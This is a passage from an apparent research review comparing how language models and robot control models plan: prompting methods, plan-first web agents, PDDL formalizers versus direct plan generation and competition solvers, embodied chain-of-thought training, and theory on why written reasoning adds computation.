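Step-Back is the closest method in this study to Kumar and Rana's model-first reasoning, because it also has the model write out constraints before planning. It raised two models' scores, left GPT-4o's unchanged and lowered Flash-Lite's by five points. This is only a partial test of model-first reasoning, because the English task descriptions already listed the requirements and effects of every action, so writing them out again could add little. The method might do better where the rules are only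 implied.

The ten impossible tasks test more directly whether written notes expose constraints. In one, the researchers removed the only truck in the destination city. The models could answer that no plan exists, but they nearly always produced a plan, whatever they had written first, and recognized the impossibility in only 32 of 360 attempts. Offline, they recognized it in 5 of 40 attempts with Step-Back, 6 with chain of thought and 1 with Plan-and-Solve, compared with 2 for the direct request. More than half of these offline successes came from a single task in which no gripper could ever pick up a ball. The models wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

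### Why acting step by step should not have been worse

The best offline result was 78%, compared with 40% online. ReAct scored below the direct request with every model. This is surprising, because Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting online can always do at least as well as planning offline.

The proof shows how an online agent can copy any offline method. The agent first looks up the task overview, the objects, the available actions and the current state, which together contain everything in the offline description. It then runs the offline method without acting in the environment, carries out the resulting plan one action at a time, and reports that it has finished. The environment has no randomness and starts in the same state, so every action has the same effect as in the offline check. The agent therefore succeeds whenever the offline method would have.

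The agent also needs enough calls to carry out its plan. A plan of *n* actions takes 4 + *n* + 1 calls, and the environment allows 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is greater. The seven-action delivery would need 12 of its 21 permitted calls. Every successful offline plan in the study fit within its limit.

The ReAct agents did not behave as the proof shows an agent could. They checked the current state before only about 6% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. Most of their failures were attempts at impossible actions. Lack of checking can't fully explain the drop, because an offline model can't check at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

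The rules also gave ReAct little chance to benefit from what should be its main advantage, the agent's ability to respond to surprises. The world was fully predictable, and the first impossible action ended the attempt. On a website, clicking the wrong button usually wastes only one step. The researchers acknowledge that a more forgiving environment would favour online agents.

The study also used old models. Its versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o date from July and August 2024, and the two Gemini 2.0 models are only slightly newer. None of the four was trained for long reasoning. We can therefore learn about the prompts from these results, but little about how well current agents plan.

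### Plan-first agents on the web

In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) split a web agent's work between two copies of Llama-3.3-70B. The plan writer turns a request into steps, such as opening a project's Contributors page and following the top contributor. The executor reads the plan and the page's code and chooses what to click or type. They tested this on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on sites that include a shop, a forum and a map. A program checks whether each task is complete. The agents used for comparison had no plan and used ReAct.

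| Tasks completed, % | Untrained executor | Executor trained on 1,113 examples | Executor trained on 923 more generated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate plan | 9.85 | 36.36 | 36.97 |
| Plan from an untrained model | 14.21 | 17.16 | 23.63 |
| Plan from a trained model | 29.63 | 42.42 | 43.63 |
| Trained model, new plan after every action | 44.24 | 48.48 | 53.94 |

Plans from an untrained model helped the untrained executor a little but made the trained executors much less accurate. Erdogan and colleagues explain that the plan writer hadn't been trained on these particular websites, so its plans misled an executor that had. Once the plan writer was trained too, its plans made the trained executors more accurate.

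Rewriting the plan after every action added another ten points to the best executor's success rate, partly because the plan then serves as a memory. For example, once the executor has opened the right page, the next plan can include the name of the top contributor, which the first plan could not. When both models also wrote reasoning before their output, the success rate rose to 57.58%.

The improvement from 36.97% to 53.94% cannot be attributed to plans alone. The plan writer was trained on about 15,000 extra plans generated by GPT-4o, a third of them aimed at weaknesses found in validation, while the agent without plans had no comparable extra training data. Replanning also adds a model call at every step.

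In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) ran the newer model gpt-oss-120b on the same 165 tasks without the special training, once as a ReAct agent and once with a separate plan writer. Both versions completed 38.8% of the tasks. The ReAct agent already had to write out its reasoning before every action, which may be why a separate plan didn't improve the result.

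Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, make a stronger claim for plans. They used written plans to retry 158 web tasks that five models without plans had failed in all 25 attempts. Each combination of models and plan format solved between 2.5% and 10.7% of the tasks at least once in five runs, and together the combinations solved 45 different tasks. The researchers attribute all of these successes to planning.

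That conclusion needs a control group in which agents without plans get the same number of fresh attempts, and the study didn't include one. The 39 combinations gave each task about 195 new attempts. Suppose an agent without a plan solves a task once in 100 attempts. It has a 78% chance of failing 25 times in a row, and then an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 195. Luck probably doesn't explain everything, because on the tasks they solved at all, many combinations succeeded in about half of the five runs, far more often than one time in 100. But the executors with plans also ran with less randomness than the original agents, which could have contributed.

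### How often to plan

ReAct has the agent reason before every action, while Plan-and-Solve plans once at the start. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) tested planning frequencies between these two. Its main environment was Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game that rewards the agent for 22 achievements. When the agent wasn't planning, it wrote only its next action, so the paper provides a rare comparison with a model that writes no reasoning.

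In a survival game, Llama-3.3-70B with no extra training earned an average reward of 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps, and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning every four steps brought a modest gain but used about 20 times as many tokens as never planning. In a second task, finding a path through a partly hidden network, agents that planned at every step doubled back the most. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that constant replanning makes an agent keep switching plans. In contrast, Erdogan and colleagues found that replanning after every action helped a lot on web tasks, but their planner had been trained to write plans, and web tasks are much shorter than a survival game.

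Paglieri and colleagues also isolated the effect of plans in training. They had the 70B model play 1,024 games while writing occasional plans, then trained one copy of a smaller Llama model on the plans and actions and another on the same actions alone. The copy trained with plans scored 0.343, and the other scored 0.286. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success in the game, the scores rose to 0.387 and 0.298, widening the gap. Because the actions were identical, the difference must come from the plan text, although that text also gave the first copy more of the larger model's knowledge to learn from. When the researchers used reinforcement learning without first training on the recorded games, planning made the small model worse. It scored 0.210 with plans and 0.274 without them.

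Results from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, follow a similar pattern. In *HiPER* (2026), switching from ReAct to a plan-then-execute prompt cut a model's success rate from 8.3% to 2.9% before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the plan-first version scored 13.1 points higher with one training method and 4.4 points higher with another.

### Plans and newer models

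More capable models might be able to use a plan without special training. In *DeliveryBench* (2025), a simulation of courier work, GPT-5 made more profit when it wrote explicit plans than when it output one action at a time, and its punctuality score rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned more with plans, but its expenses rose by more than its earnings, so its profit fell.

Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, tested three models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families on 40 tasks in customer service and office software. The models could always reason before acting, and in some runs they were also given a ready-made plan. Across 1,080 attempts, the effect of the plans on the success rate ranged from a loss of 19.4 points to a gain of 8.3, depending on the model, the plan and the type of task. For the customer-service tasks, none of the differences was distinguishable from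 zero. The agents tended to follow the plans, but the alternative plans differed only in which record to look up first. Either order was acceptable, so even following a plan perfectly could do little to improve the outcome.

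## The case for letting the model produce the actions itself

If newer models gain little from a ready-made plan, they may also gain little from a formal description and a solver. On this view, formalizers were a workaround for models that lost track of long plans. A model that can follow a long plan can read the task, reason for as long as it needs and write out the actions itself.

If a formalizer faithfully describes a share *f* of tasks, and the solver finds a plan for a share *s* of those, the pipeline succeeds on roughly *f* × *s* of all tasks. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-4 planned correctly only 17% of the time, so a formalizer that got 7 in 10 descriptions right was a big improvement. For a model that succeeds directly 97% of the time, the same formalizer would lower the success rate to about 70% at best, and even a perfect one could add only three points. The formula slightly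 underestimates the pipeline's success, because some errors in a description don't affect the plan. Better models also write better descriptions, so *f* should rise too. The advantage of formalizers should therefore shrink as models improve, but it won't necessarily become a disadvantage.

Translating a problem into an intermediate representation sometimes gives less accurate results than having the model solve it directly, as it did in most of the scheduling and puzzle tests that Amonkar and colleagues ran.

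A formal language can also leave out part of the task. Suppose the customer in the delivery example adds that package 1 is fragile, and that the driver should avoid rough roads unless the detour is much longer. A language model can work from that request as written, but a formalizer first has to turn "rough" and "much longer" into facts or costs. The solver may restrict the language further. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instructs its formalizer to remove numerical quantities and conditional effects from its PDDL because the solver can't handle them. Without numerical quantities, the formalizer may have to divide the day into separate time slots to schedule a one-hour meeting.

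Direct planning has also improved quickly, though unevenly. On the three domains in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, the direct success rate rose from 22.6% with Claude 3.5 to 56.1% with Claude 4.6, from 57.9% to 97.9%, and from 0% to 60.5%.

### Frontier models against competition solvers

The strongest evidence for direct generation comes from Corrêa and colleagues, who compared language models with the solvers that won the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight competition domains, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The tasks were much harder than those in PlanBench, the usual test of planning by language models. PlanBench's BlocksWorld problems have at most 5 blocks, while the new ones had up to 477. The solvers had 30 minutes for each task.

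Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best solver, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as LAMA, an older solver that researchers often use as a baseline. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved only 20, so nearly all the progress came with models trained to reason.

| Tasks solved out of 45 | Scorpion Maidu | Best of three solvers | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
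|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 29 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| ChildSnack | 23 | 31 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 34 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 38 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
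| All 360 tasks | 234 | 253 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

A lead of 11 tasks in 360, from one attempt at each, is close to a tie. The lead also depends on choosing a single solver. The third column gives the best score among the three solvers in each domain, and those scores add up to 253. Someone who ran all three solvers on every task would therefore solve at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and would still need only an ordinary computer.

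Gemini 3.1 Pro did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in making sandwiches or collecting spanners. The solvers clearly outperformed it on lifts, rovers and box-pushing (Sokoban), probably for different reasons. The lift tasks need little search but very long plans, up to 1,438 steps in LAMA's solutions. In Sokoban, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Planning well therefore requires seeing which positions will still be reachable many moves later.

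Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that this kind of foresight is a separate skill. They tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning. Some questions were about single steps, such as which actions are possible now, and others were about the whole problem, such as which facts can never become true or must become true in every successful plan. In the delivery example, every successful plan has to bring the truck to Dijon with package 1 on board. The statistical model that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers had two abilities. It multiplied a probability for each to get the chance of success, so strength in one couldn't make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the single-step ability but barely changed the whole-problem one. The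 models were far smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and answering questions about a problem is different from solving it, so this is only a possible explanation for the Sokoban scores.

### Random names

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every meaningful name in the tasks with a random string, so that the models could not use what they associate with words like "truck" or "stack". The number of tasks solved fell from 205 to 152 for GPT-5 and from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

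The reasoning text showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the disguised task anyway. It consistently identified BlocksWorld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. With the disguise, the model solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If the score depended mainly on recognition, it should have fallen less in the recognised domains, so memory of well-known puzzles seems to explain little of it.

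Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this test on later models. Scores were rising fast, so the 2026 results probably understate what the best current models can do.

### What "direct" meant in that contest

The models in this study planned from ready-made PDDL files rather than from an ordinary request. Their prompt also included two examples from other domains, each with a sample task and its plan. The models had no tools, but they could reason at length before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, could use up to 65,536 tokens.

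The models and the solvers received the same PDDL, so the study compares search by a model with search by a solver. It doesn't test whether structure helps, because both started from a formal description and the models also wrote a great deal of reasoning. The result still undermines one premise of the case for formalizers, that language models are bad at searching through long chains of actions. But it doesn't show whether a model that starts from English does better by planning directly or by writing PDDL first.

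The reasoning text also shows how a model can handle such large problems. In BlocksWorld, Gemini often avoided the search by first putting every block on the table.

A serious objection to direct generation is that it uses far more computing resources than a solver. The solvers ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, and they typically solve a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. Anyone who already has a correct PDDL file has little reason to use a language model when a solver does about as well. Direct generation is more useful when no such file exists, but this study did not test that situation.

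### The same models with and without a solver

La Malfa and colleagues started from problems in English and tested each model both alone and with a solver. In their pipeline, the model first lists the agents, goals and constraints in a structured file, then writes both PDDL files and passes them to a solver. The model reads the error messages and either chooses a repair prompt, such as one for faulty syntax or missing constraints, or has a new one written for the problem. The pipeline allows up to four rounds. Finally, a language model translates the solver's plan back into English.

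They used four PlanBench tasks and three scheduling tasks from Google's Natural Plan benchmark. Each score is an average over three runs of 50 problems.

| Success rate, % (alone / with solver) | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 / 90.0 | 99.2 / 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 / 100.0 | 96.8 / 97.5 |
| BlocksWorld, disguised names | 33.3 / 100.0 | 97.0 / 97.3 |
| Logistics, disguised names | 7.3 / 100.0 | 97.5 / 97.3 |
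| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 / 85.3 | 93.0 / 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 / 81.3 | 84.4 / 84.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 / 3.3 | 98.4 / 98.0 |

On PlanBench, the solver raised GPT-5.4's average from 28% to 97.5%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% or higher on every task with or without it. The solver didn't help either model much on the scheduling tasks.

GPT-5.4 scored suspiciously low on its own, given that GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 76.6% alone on the same four PlanBench tasks. The likely cause is GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, which is "none" unless a developer raises it, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists "high" as the default. La Malfa and colleagues don't state which settings they used. If they left the defaults in place, the table compares a solver with a GPT model that wasn't reasoning and a Gemini model that was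 reasoning at length. The 70-point gain for GPT-5.4 would then be weak evidence about strong models at their best. An inexpensive rerun of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort would settle the question.

The two Gemini models give a better indication of how the gain changes as models improve. On PlanBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 74.7% alone and 89.7% with the solver. This 15-point gain had disappeared by Gemini 3 Flash, but that model scored 97% on its own, which left almost no room for improvement. PlanBench may have become too easy, and the solver's advantage could return on harder tasks.

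The solver did not help Gemini 3 Flash on the one harder test that included it, in which La Malfa and colleagues used Sokoban puzzles with corridors 90 to 100 squares long. Gemini 3 Flash solved 76% of them alone and 68% with the solver. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 20%, the study's clearest case of translation making a capable model worse. The solver did help the two models that scored lower on their own, raising GPT-5 from 34% to 40% and GPT-5-mini from about 13% to 34%.

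### A language model as judge

In the main comparison, GPT-5-mini judged whether each English plan was correct by checking it against a reference answer. To see how consistent it was, La Malfa and colleagues had it judge the same GPT-5.4 results three times. The score for GPT-5.4 alone varied by 6.8 points on average and by 12 points on meeting planning. With the solver, the score varied by 3.7 points on average. Inconsistent judging could therefore explain a difference like 85.3% against 81.3%, but not a gap of 70 points.

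Comparing an answer with a single reference is also a poor test when several answers are valid. La Malfa and colleagues found calendar problems that had more than one acceptable time but only one labelled as correct. A program like VAL avoids this problem because it executes the plan, and it would have suited the PlanBench tasks well.

La Malfa and colleagues attribute the poor trip-planning scores to ambiguous labels, which is only partly convincing. The reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, so three days in Lyon and four in Paris fit into six days. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count the travel day only for the city of departure, so the same trip takes seven. It is fair to call the labels ambiguous, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4% against them, so a model can evidently follow the rule. A formalizer that misreads the rule will give the solver the wrong problem. GPT-5.4 scored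 3.3% with the solver, no better than it did alone.

### Thirty blocks or several hundred

Corrêa and colleagues' models solved up to 35 of 45 BlocksWorld tasks in a set with problems of up to 477 blocks. This result is hard to reconcile with that of Jiang and colleagues, whose models directly solved 20% or fewer of the BlocksWorld-XXL problems with 30 blocks.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) report results that make the conflict stronger in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on BlocksWorld problems with known shortest plans. In one series, the model had to dig one particular block out of each tower of five to eight blocks and stack all of these goal blocks together. It produced shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, or at least 500 blocks in total.

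The shortest plan in this series is easy to calculate. Removing each block that covers a goal block takes two actions, and so does placing each goal block after the first:

*shortest plan* = 2 × (blocks covering the goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1)

A problem with 100 goal blocks and three blocks on top of each takes 600 + 198 = 798 actions. In its successful plans, Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per action regardless of problem size, so this problem would take around 37,500 tokens. Failures clustered at the highest token counts. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model works through the problem step by step, using its reasoning text as memory, and fails when it runs out of space for that text.

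Some of their claims need discounting. They write that the model outperforms conventional solvers, but they gave LAMA only 60 seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Corrêa and colleagues' study. They describe the model's plans as tracking the optimum perfectly, but report that it solved about 58% of this series and only 21% optimally. They also credit the earlier study with solutions for up to 477 blocks, but that is the size of the largest task in the test set, and Corrêa and colleagues don't report that any model solved it. These problems don't change the basic finding that a language model can sometimes write correct plans of several hundred actions.

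| | Jiang and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues | Bohnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and others | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Problem given in | English, with the rules also in PDDL | PDDL | PDDL |
| Sample plan in the prompt | A generic plan, partly with actions that don't exist in the task | Complete plans from two other domains | A shortest plan for a small BlocksWorld problem |
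| Reasoning allowance | Not stated | Provider's default | Set dynamically by the model |
| Check on direct plans | VAL | VAL | VAL |
| Direct result | 20% or lower at 30 blocks | 34 of 45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 5 to 477 blocks | About 58% in the series above, with up to 220 goal blocks |

Differences in scoring can't explain the conflict. Jiang and colleagues gave formalizers credit for a matching file, but they checked direct plans with the same program as the other two studies and accepted any valid plan.

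A shortage of reasoning tokens is also unlikely, at least for Gemini 3 Flash. A 30-block problem needs at most 60 moves, or 120 actions. At 47 tokens per action, that is about 5,600 tokens, less than a tenth of what Gemini 3.1 Pro could use. Gemini 3 Flash may need more tokens per action, but it would have to need far more to run out, unless the researchers lowered its default setting or capped its output.

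The English input probably matters less than it seems, because the BlocksWorld-XXL descriptions are nearly as explicit as a PDDL file. DeepSeek-R1 also did well when producing actions directly from natural English in Huang and Zhang's BlocksWorld test. The one remaining disadvantage is that a model that reads "block 1" has to infer that the checker requires `block1`, while a PDDL file gives the exact name of every object.

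Model tier is a more plausible cause, since both reasoning models in Jiang and colleagues' study were the cheaper "Flash" versions. Yet DeepSeek-R1, which is older than either Flash model, solved 19 of the 45 BlocksWorld tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' study. One of the two Flash models, Gemini 3 Flash, also scored 97% on its own on La Malfa and colleagues' disguised BlocksWorld. Those problems had at most 5 blocks, but Jiang and colleagues saw only a "spark" of planning ability in the same model at 5 blocks.

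The prompt may account for part of that difference. Jiang and colleagues' sample plan for BlocksWorld contains the line `(pick-up block1 hand)`, and the prompt ends with an instruction to follow the template for every problem. But their domain file calls the action `pickup`, and the action takes only the name of the block. VAL would reject a plan that copied the sample, even if its moves were sensible. La Malfa and colleagues' judge read plans in English, where such a mistake would not matter.

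This mistake could make it look as if the models failed because the problems were larger. In the 5-block problem that Jiang and colleagues print, the goal is to have every block on the table. A plan only needs to unstack blocks and put them down, so it never uses the faulty name. Most larger problems involve building stacks, which usually means picking blocks up from the table. However, the prompt also tells the model to follow the domain file exactly, which a careful model would do. The faulty sample can't explain why direct generation scored close to zero on Jiang and colleagues' transport task, where the sample plan uses actions that suit the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 of 45 transport tasks from PDDL.

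The most likely explanation is therefore that the models were weaker and the prompt was harder, with the number of blocks mattering less than the 30-block figure suggests. Nobody has tested this. The simplest experiment would be to correct the sample plan and rerun Gemini 3 Flash on the same problems. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro on them would isolate the effect of model tier, and giving both models the problems once in English and once in PDDL would isolate the effect of the input language. Each run would also need to record the reasoning setting and the number of tokens used, to distinguish a model that ran out of tokens from one that made errors in tracking the blocks.

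## The case that training and extra computation explain the gain

The content of an intermediate representation may matter less than it has seemed so far. The earlier arguments depend on a solver, or the model itself, using that content to choose actions. But learning to write plans or reasoning during training might improve a model so much that it acts better even when it writes nothing. Or writing might help only because it gives the model more computation before it acts, whatever the words are. A developer could then delete the text in the first case, or replace it with meaningless text in the second, and lose little accuracy. The main reason to keep the original text would be oversight.

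In Paglieri and colleagues' survival game, a small model scored higher when it was trained on plans as well as actions, which is some evidence for the training explanation. But the model also wrote plans while it played, so the gain could have come from either the training or the writing. To separate the two, researchers need to test a model that was trained to write out its reasoning but acts without writing any. The most thorough tests of this kind come from robotics.

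### What a robot writes before it moves

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and outputs a robot's next movement. Researchers usually build one by further training a model that learned from images and text on the internet, using recordings of people operating a robot. One such model, OpenVLA, outputs seven tokens for each movement, each standing for a number that controls part of the arm or gripper.

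Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained the same kind of model to write out its reasoning first, which raised its output to about 350 tokens per movement. They call the reasoning "embodied" because much of it concerns where the robot and the objects are. A simplified example, with made-up coordinates, looks like this:

```
TASK:    put the carrot in the red bowl
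PLAN:    go to carrot; grasp it; go to bowl; release it
SUBTASK: the gripper holds the carrot, so go to bowl
MOVE:    right
GRIPPER: [112, 87]
OBJECTS: carrot [104, 80, 125, 96]
         red bowl [160, 90, 205, 130]
```

The numbers give the gripper's position in the camera image as a single point and each object's position as a box around it. An object detector, a Gemini model and other software generated these texts in a week for more than 2.5 million steps of existing robot recordings.

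The researchers then tested a real robot arm on tasks that included unfamiliar objects and instructions, with 314 trials for each version of the model. About half the trials used a camera position that wasn't in the training data.

| Tasks completed, % | Familiar camera view | Unfamiliar camera view |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 44 | 30 |
| Reasoning about subtasks only | 48 | 48 |
| Full embodied reasoning | 66 | 64 |

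The first and last rows use the same base model and the same robot recordings. With the familiar view, writing about subtasks added 4 points, and writing about movements and positions added another 18. With the unfamiliar view, the two kinds of writing added about the same amount. RT-2-X, which has 55 billion parameters to OpenVLA's 7 billion, scored 47% and 48% without writing any reasoning.

The training data offers another possible explanation for this result, which otherwise looks like strong evidence for writing before acting. The reasoning labels contained information that the original recordings lacked, such as the names and locations of objects. Learning this information might have made the model better at controlling a robot even if it never wrote any of it down afterwards. There was also a small sign that the model didn't have to rewrite all the text at every step. In 25 trials,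 the robot succeeded 72% of the time when it updated its high-level reasoning only every five steps, compared with 63% when it rewrote everything at every step.

### Training with the reasoning and running without it

Several of the same researchers then investigated why the method works. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, considered three explanations:

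- **Better internal features.** A model can't write down where the carrot is without detecting it, and whatever it learns in order to do so may also help it steer the gripper.
- **Easier learning.** With the reasoning in view during training, the model can start with the simple link between "move right" and a motor command, and learn the harder link between image and command later.
- **More computation.** Producing hundreds of extra tokens takes more processing, which might improve the final decision.

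The researchers designed training methods to isolate each explanation. To test whether reasoning helps a model learn better features, they trained one model first on writing reasoning and then on acting, and another on both skills at once but in separate examples. A third model learned to write reasoning followed by an action, but some of its training examples left out the reasoning, so it could also act without reasoning. To test whether reasoning makes actions easier to learn, they supplied it as input during training and never required the model to produce it. To test whether extra computation helps, they inserted 100, 200 or 300 blank "thinking tokens" before each action, both in training and at run time.

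| Training method | Output before acting at run time | Simulated success, % | Real-robot success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Nothing | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| Full embodied reasoning | Reasoning | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning first, actions afterwards | Nothing | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Reasoning and actions in separate examples | Nothing | 69.3 | Not tested |
| Reasoning before actions, sometimes omitted | Nothing | 76.4 | 60.4 |
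| Reasoning supplied as input, sometimes omitted | Nothing | 70.3 | Not tested |
| Blank tokens | Blank tokens | 63.4 to 63.9 | Not tested |

The simulated tasks came from LIBERO-90, a set of 90 household jobs such as closing a drawer or putting a pan on a stove. A trial failed if the robot hadn't finished after 400 steps. Each of the nine models attempted every task 50 times in each of three versions of the set, for a total of 121,500 trials. In two of the versions, the objects started outside their usual areas. The real-robot tests had 444 trials, 111 for each of four models.

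In simulation, the model trained with reasoning sometimes omitted did as well without writing any text as the full method did with hundreds of tokens. The text written at run time therefore contributed almost nothing on these tasks, either through its content or the computation used to generate it. The blank tokens lowered success by almost 4 points.

Training a model to produce the reasoning also helped more than only including it in the input. The models that scored 76.4% and 70.3% were trained with the same text before the same actions, but only the first was also trained to predict the text. Training on reasoning before actions gave 72.8%, while training on both at once with the same data gave 69.3%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model trained on both at once learned a poor way of linking images to actions before its internal features had improved, but they didn't test this.

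On the real robot, full reasoning performed best, scoring 27 points higher than the model without reasoning. The model that learned reasoning first gained 19 points, and the one trained with reasoning sometimes omitted gained only 10. Chen and colleagues think LIBERO-90 is narrow enough for a model to memorise the reasoning for each task, whereas the recordings for the real robot cover thousands of tasks. With reasoning switched off, the real robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle, mistakes that written object locations and movement notes might prevent.

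The clearest differences were on particular tasks. When the target was high up, the robot succeeded in 58% of trials with written reasoning and in 33% or fewer with the alternatives. When it had to place one vegetable to the left or right of another, both models that had learned from reasoning but wrote none succeeded every time, compared with 75% of trials for the model that wrote its reasoning and 62.5% for the model that had never learned any. Each of these figures comes from about a dozen trials or fewer. Across all tasks, written reasoning succeeded in 86 of 111 trials and learning reasoning first succeeded in 77, a gap that could easily be chance. The other alternative succeeded in 67, and its gap from written reasoning is less likely to be chance.

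Speed gives developers a practical reason to drop the text anyway. The robot chose three or four actions per second without full reasoning, but could choose only about one with it, even on a faster chip with optimised software.

### A much larger robot study

A team from Xiaomi Robotics, Tsinghua University and other institutions tested the training explanation on far more data in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026). They automatically labelled nearly 979,000 robot recordings, about 2,600 hours, and used them to train a model called ERVLA. During training, the model learns to write reasoning, though some examples omit it. After training, it acts without writing any reasoning.

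Removing the reasoning labels from training lowered ERVLA's success rate from 86.9% to 70.8% on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that varies conditions such as camera angle, lighting and the wording of instructions. On VLABench, a harder simulated test, it fell from 53.2% to 40.9%. ERVLA doesn't need to write reasoning at run time, so the gains from these labels come from training.

However, the labels alone did not produce these gains. ERVLA also has a component that proposes several movements during training and learns to predict how good each one is. A version with the reasoning labels but without this component scored 61.9% on LIBERO-Plus, lower than the version with the component but no labels. Reasoning data seems to help only if the training method connects it closely to the actions.

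The researchers also tested which parts of the reasoning were useful, using a simpler model that writes its reasoning before its actions. Without reasoning, the model scored 19.0% on VLABench. Adding only the goal, only the plan or only the current subtask lowered the score by about a point. Adding a phrase for the next movement raised it by 4.1 points, a path for the gripper by 4.8, and everything together by 8.2. The most useful parts were already close to actions, while the goals and plans that an overseer would most want to read did not improve accuracy on their own. However, Zawalski and colleagues found that reasoning about subtasks alone helped a lot with an unfamiliar camera view.

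Pretraining the simpler model on more reasoning data, from four large collections of labelled recordings, lowered its scores on all nine tests by 1.6 to 3.6 points compared with no pretraining. The researchers blame errors in the written text, which carry over into the actions that follow. Many of the automatic labels were also unreliable. For example, the box around a stationary object could move from one frame to the next. Pretraining with only these boxes as reasoning lowered the score by 6.1 points, but the drop was 1.0 when some training examples omitted them.

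On real robots, ERVLA completed 55% of tasks, while Zawalski and colleagues' method, which writes its reasoning before acting, completed 24%. The two systems differ in their base models, their training data and the way they generate movements, so the comparison reveals little about the effect of written reasoning, even though it seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that full reasoning worked best on a real robot. Some of the reported success rates, such as 97% and 31%, also don't seem to fit the paper's description of 25 trials at each level of difficulty, which can only give multiples of 4%.

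### How writing adds steps to a calculation

The computation explanation has a mathematical basis. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a fixed number of layers. A transformer can work on many tokens in parallel within a layer, but if each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, a long calculation can run out of layers. Writing out intermediate results gets around this limit, because the model takes each result back as input and can continue the calculation from the first layer.

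Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits built from simple logic gates (AND, OR and NOT). They consider a transformer with a fixed number of layers that stores each number with a fixed number of bits, and let the length *n* of its input grow. They prove that:

- without written steps, it can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, a class known as AC⁰;
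- with *T*(*n*) written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with *T*(*n*) gates can solve, where *T* is any polynomial.

The second result also requires the network's width to grow in proportion to log *n*, enough to give every position its own number. In the proof, the model writes the output of one gate per token. To compute the next gate, it looks up that gate's two inputs in the text so far, combines them and writes the result. The model can therefore evaluate a deep circuit by writing a long text, without needing more layers.

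Very short notes don't help, at least in the limit. If the number of written steps grows only as fast as log *n*, the model remains within AC⁰, because there are so few possible notes that a circuit could check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

The researchers also trained small transformers on tasks that differ in how much they depend on step-by-step work. In one task, models had to work out the combined result of a long series of shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, they were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle did well, even with few layers.

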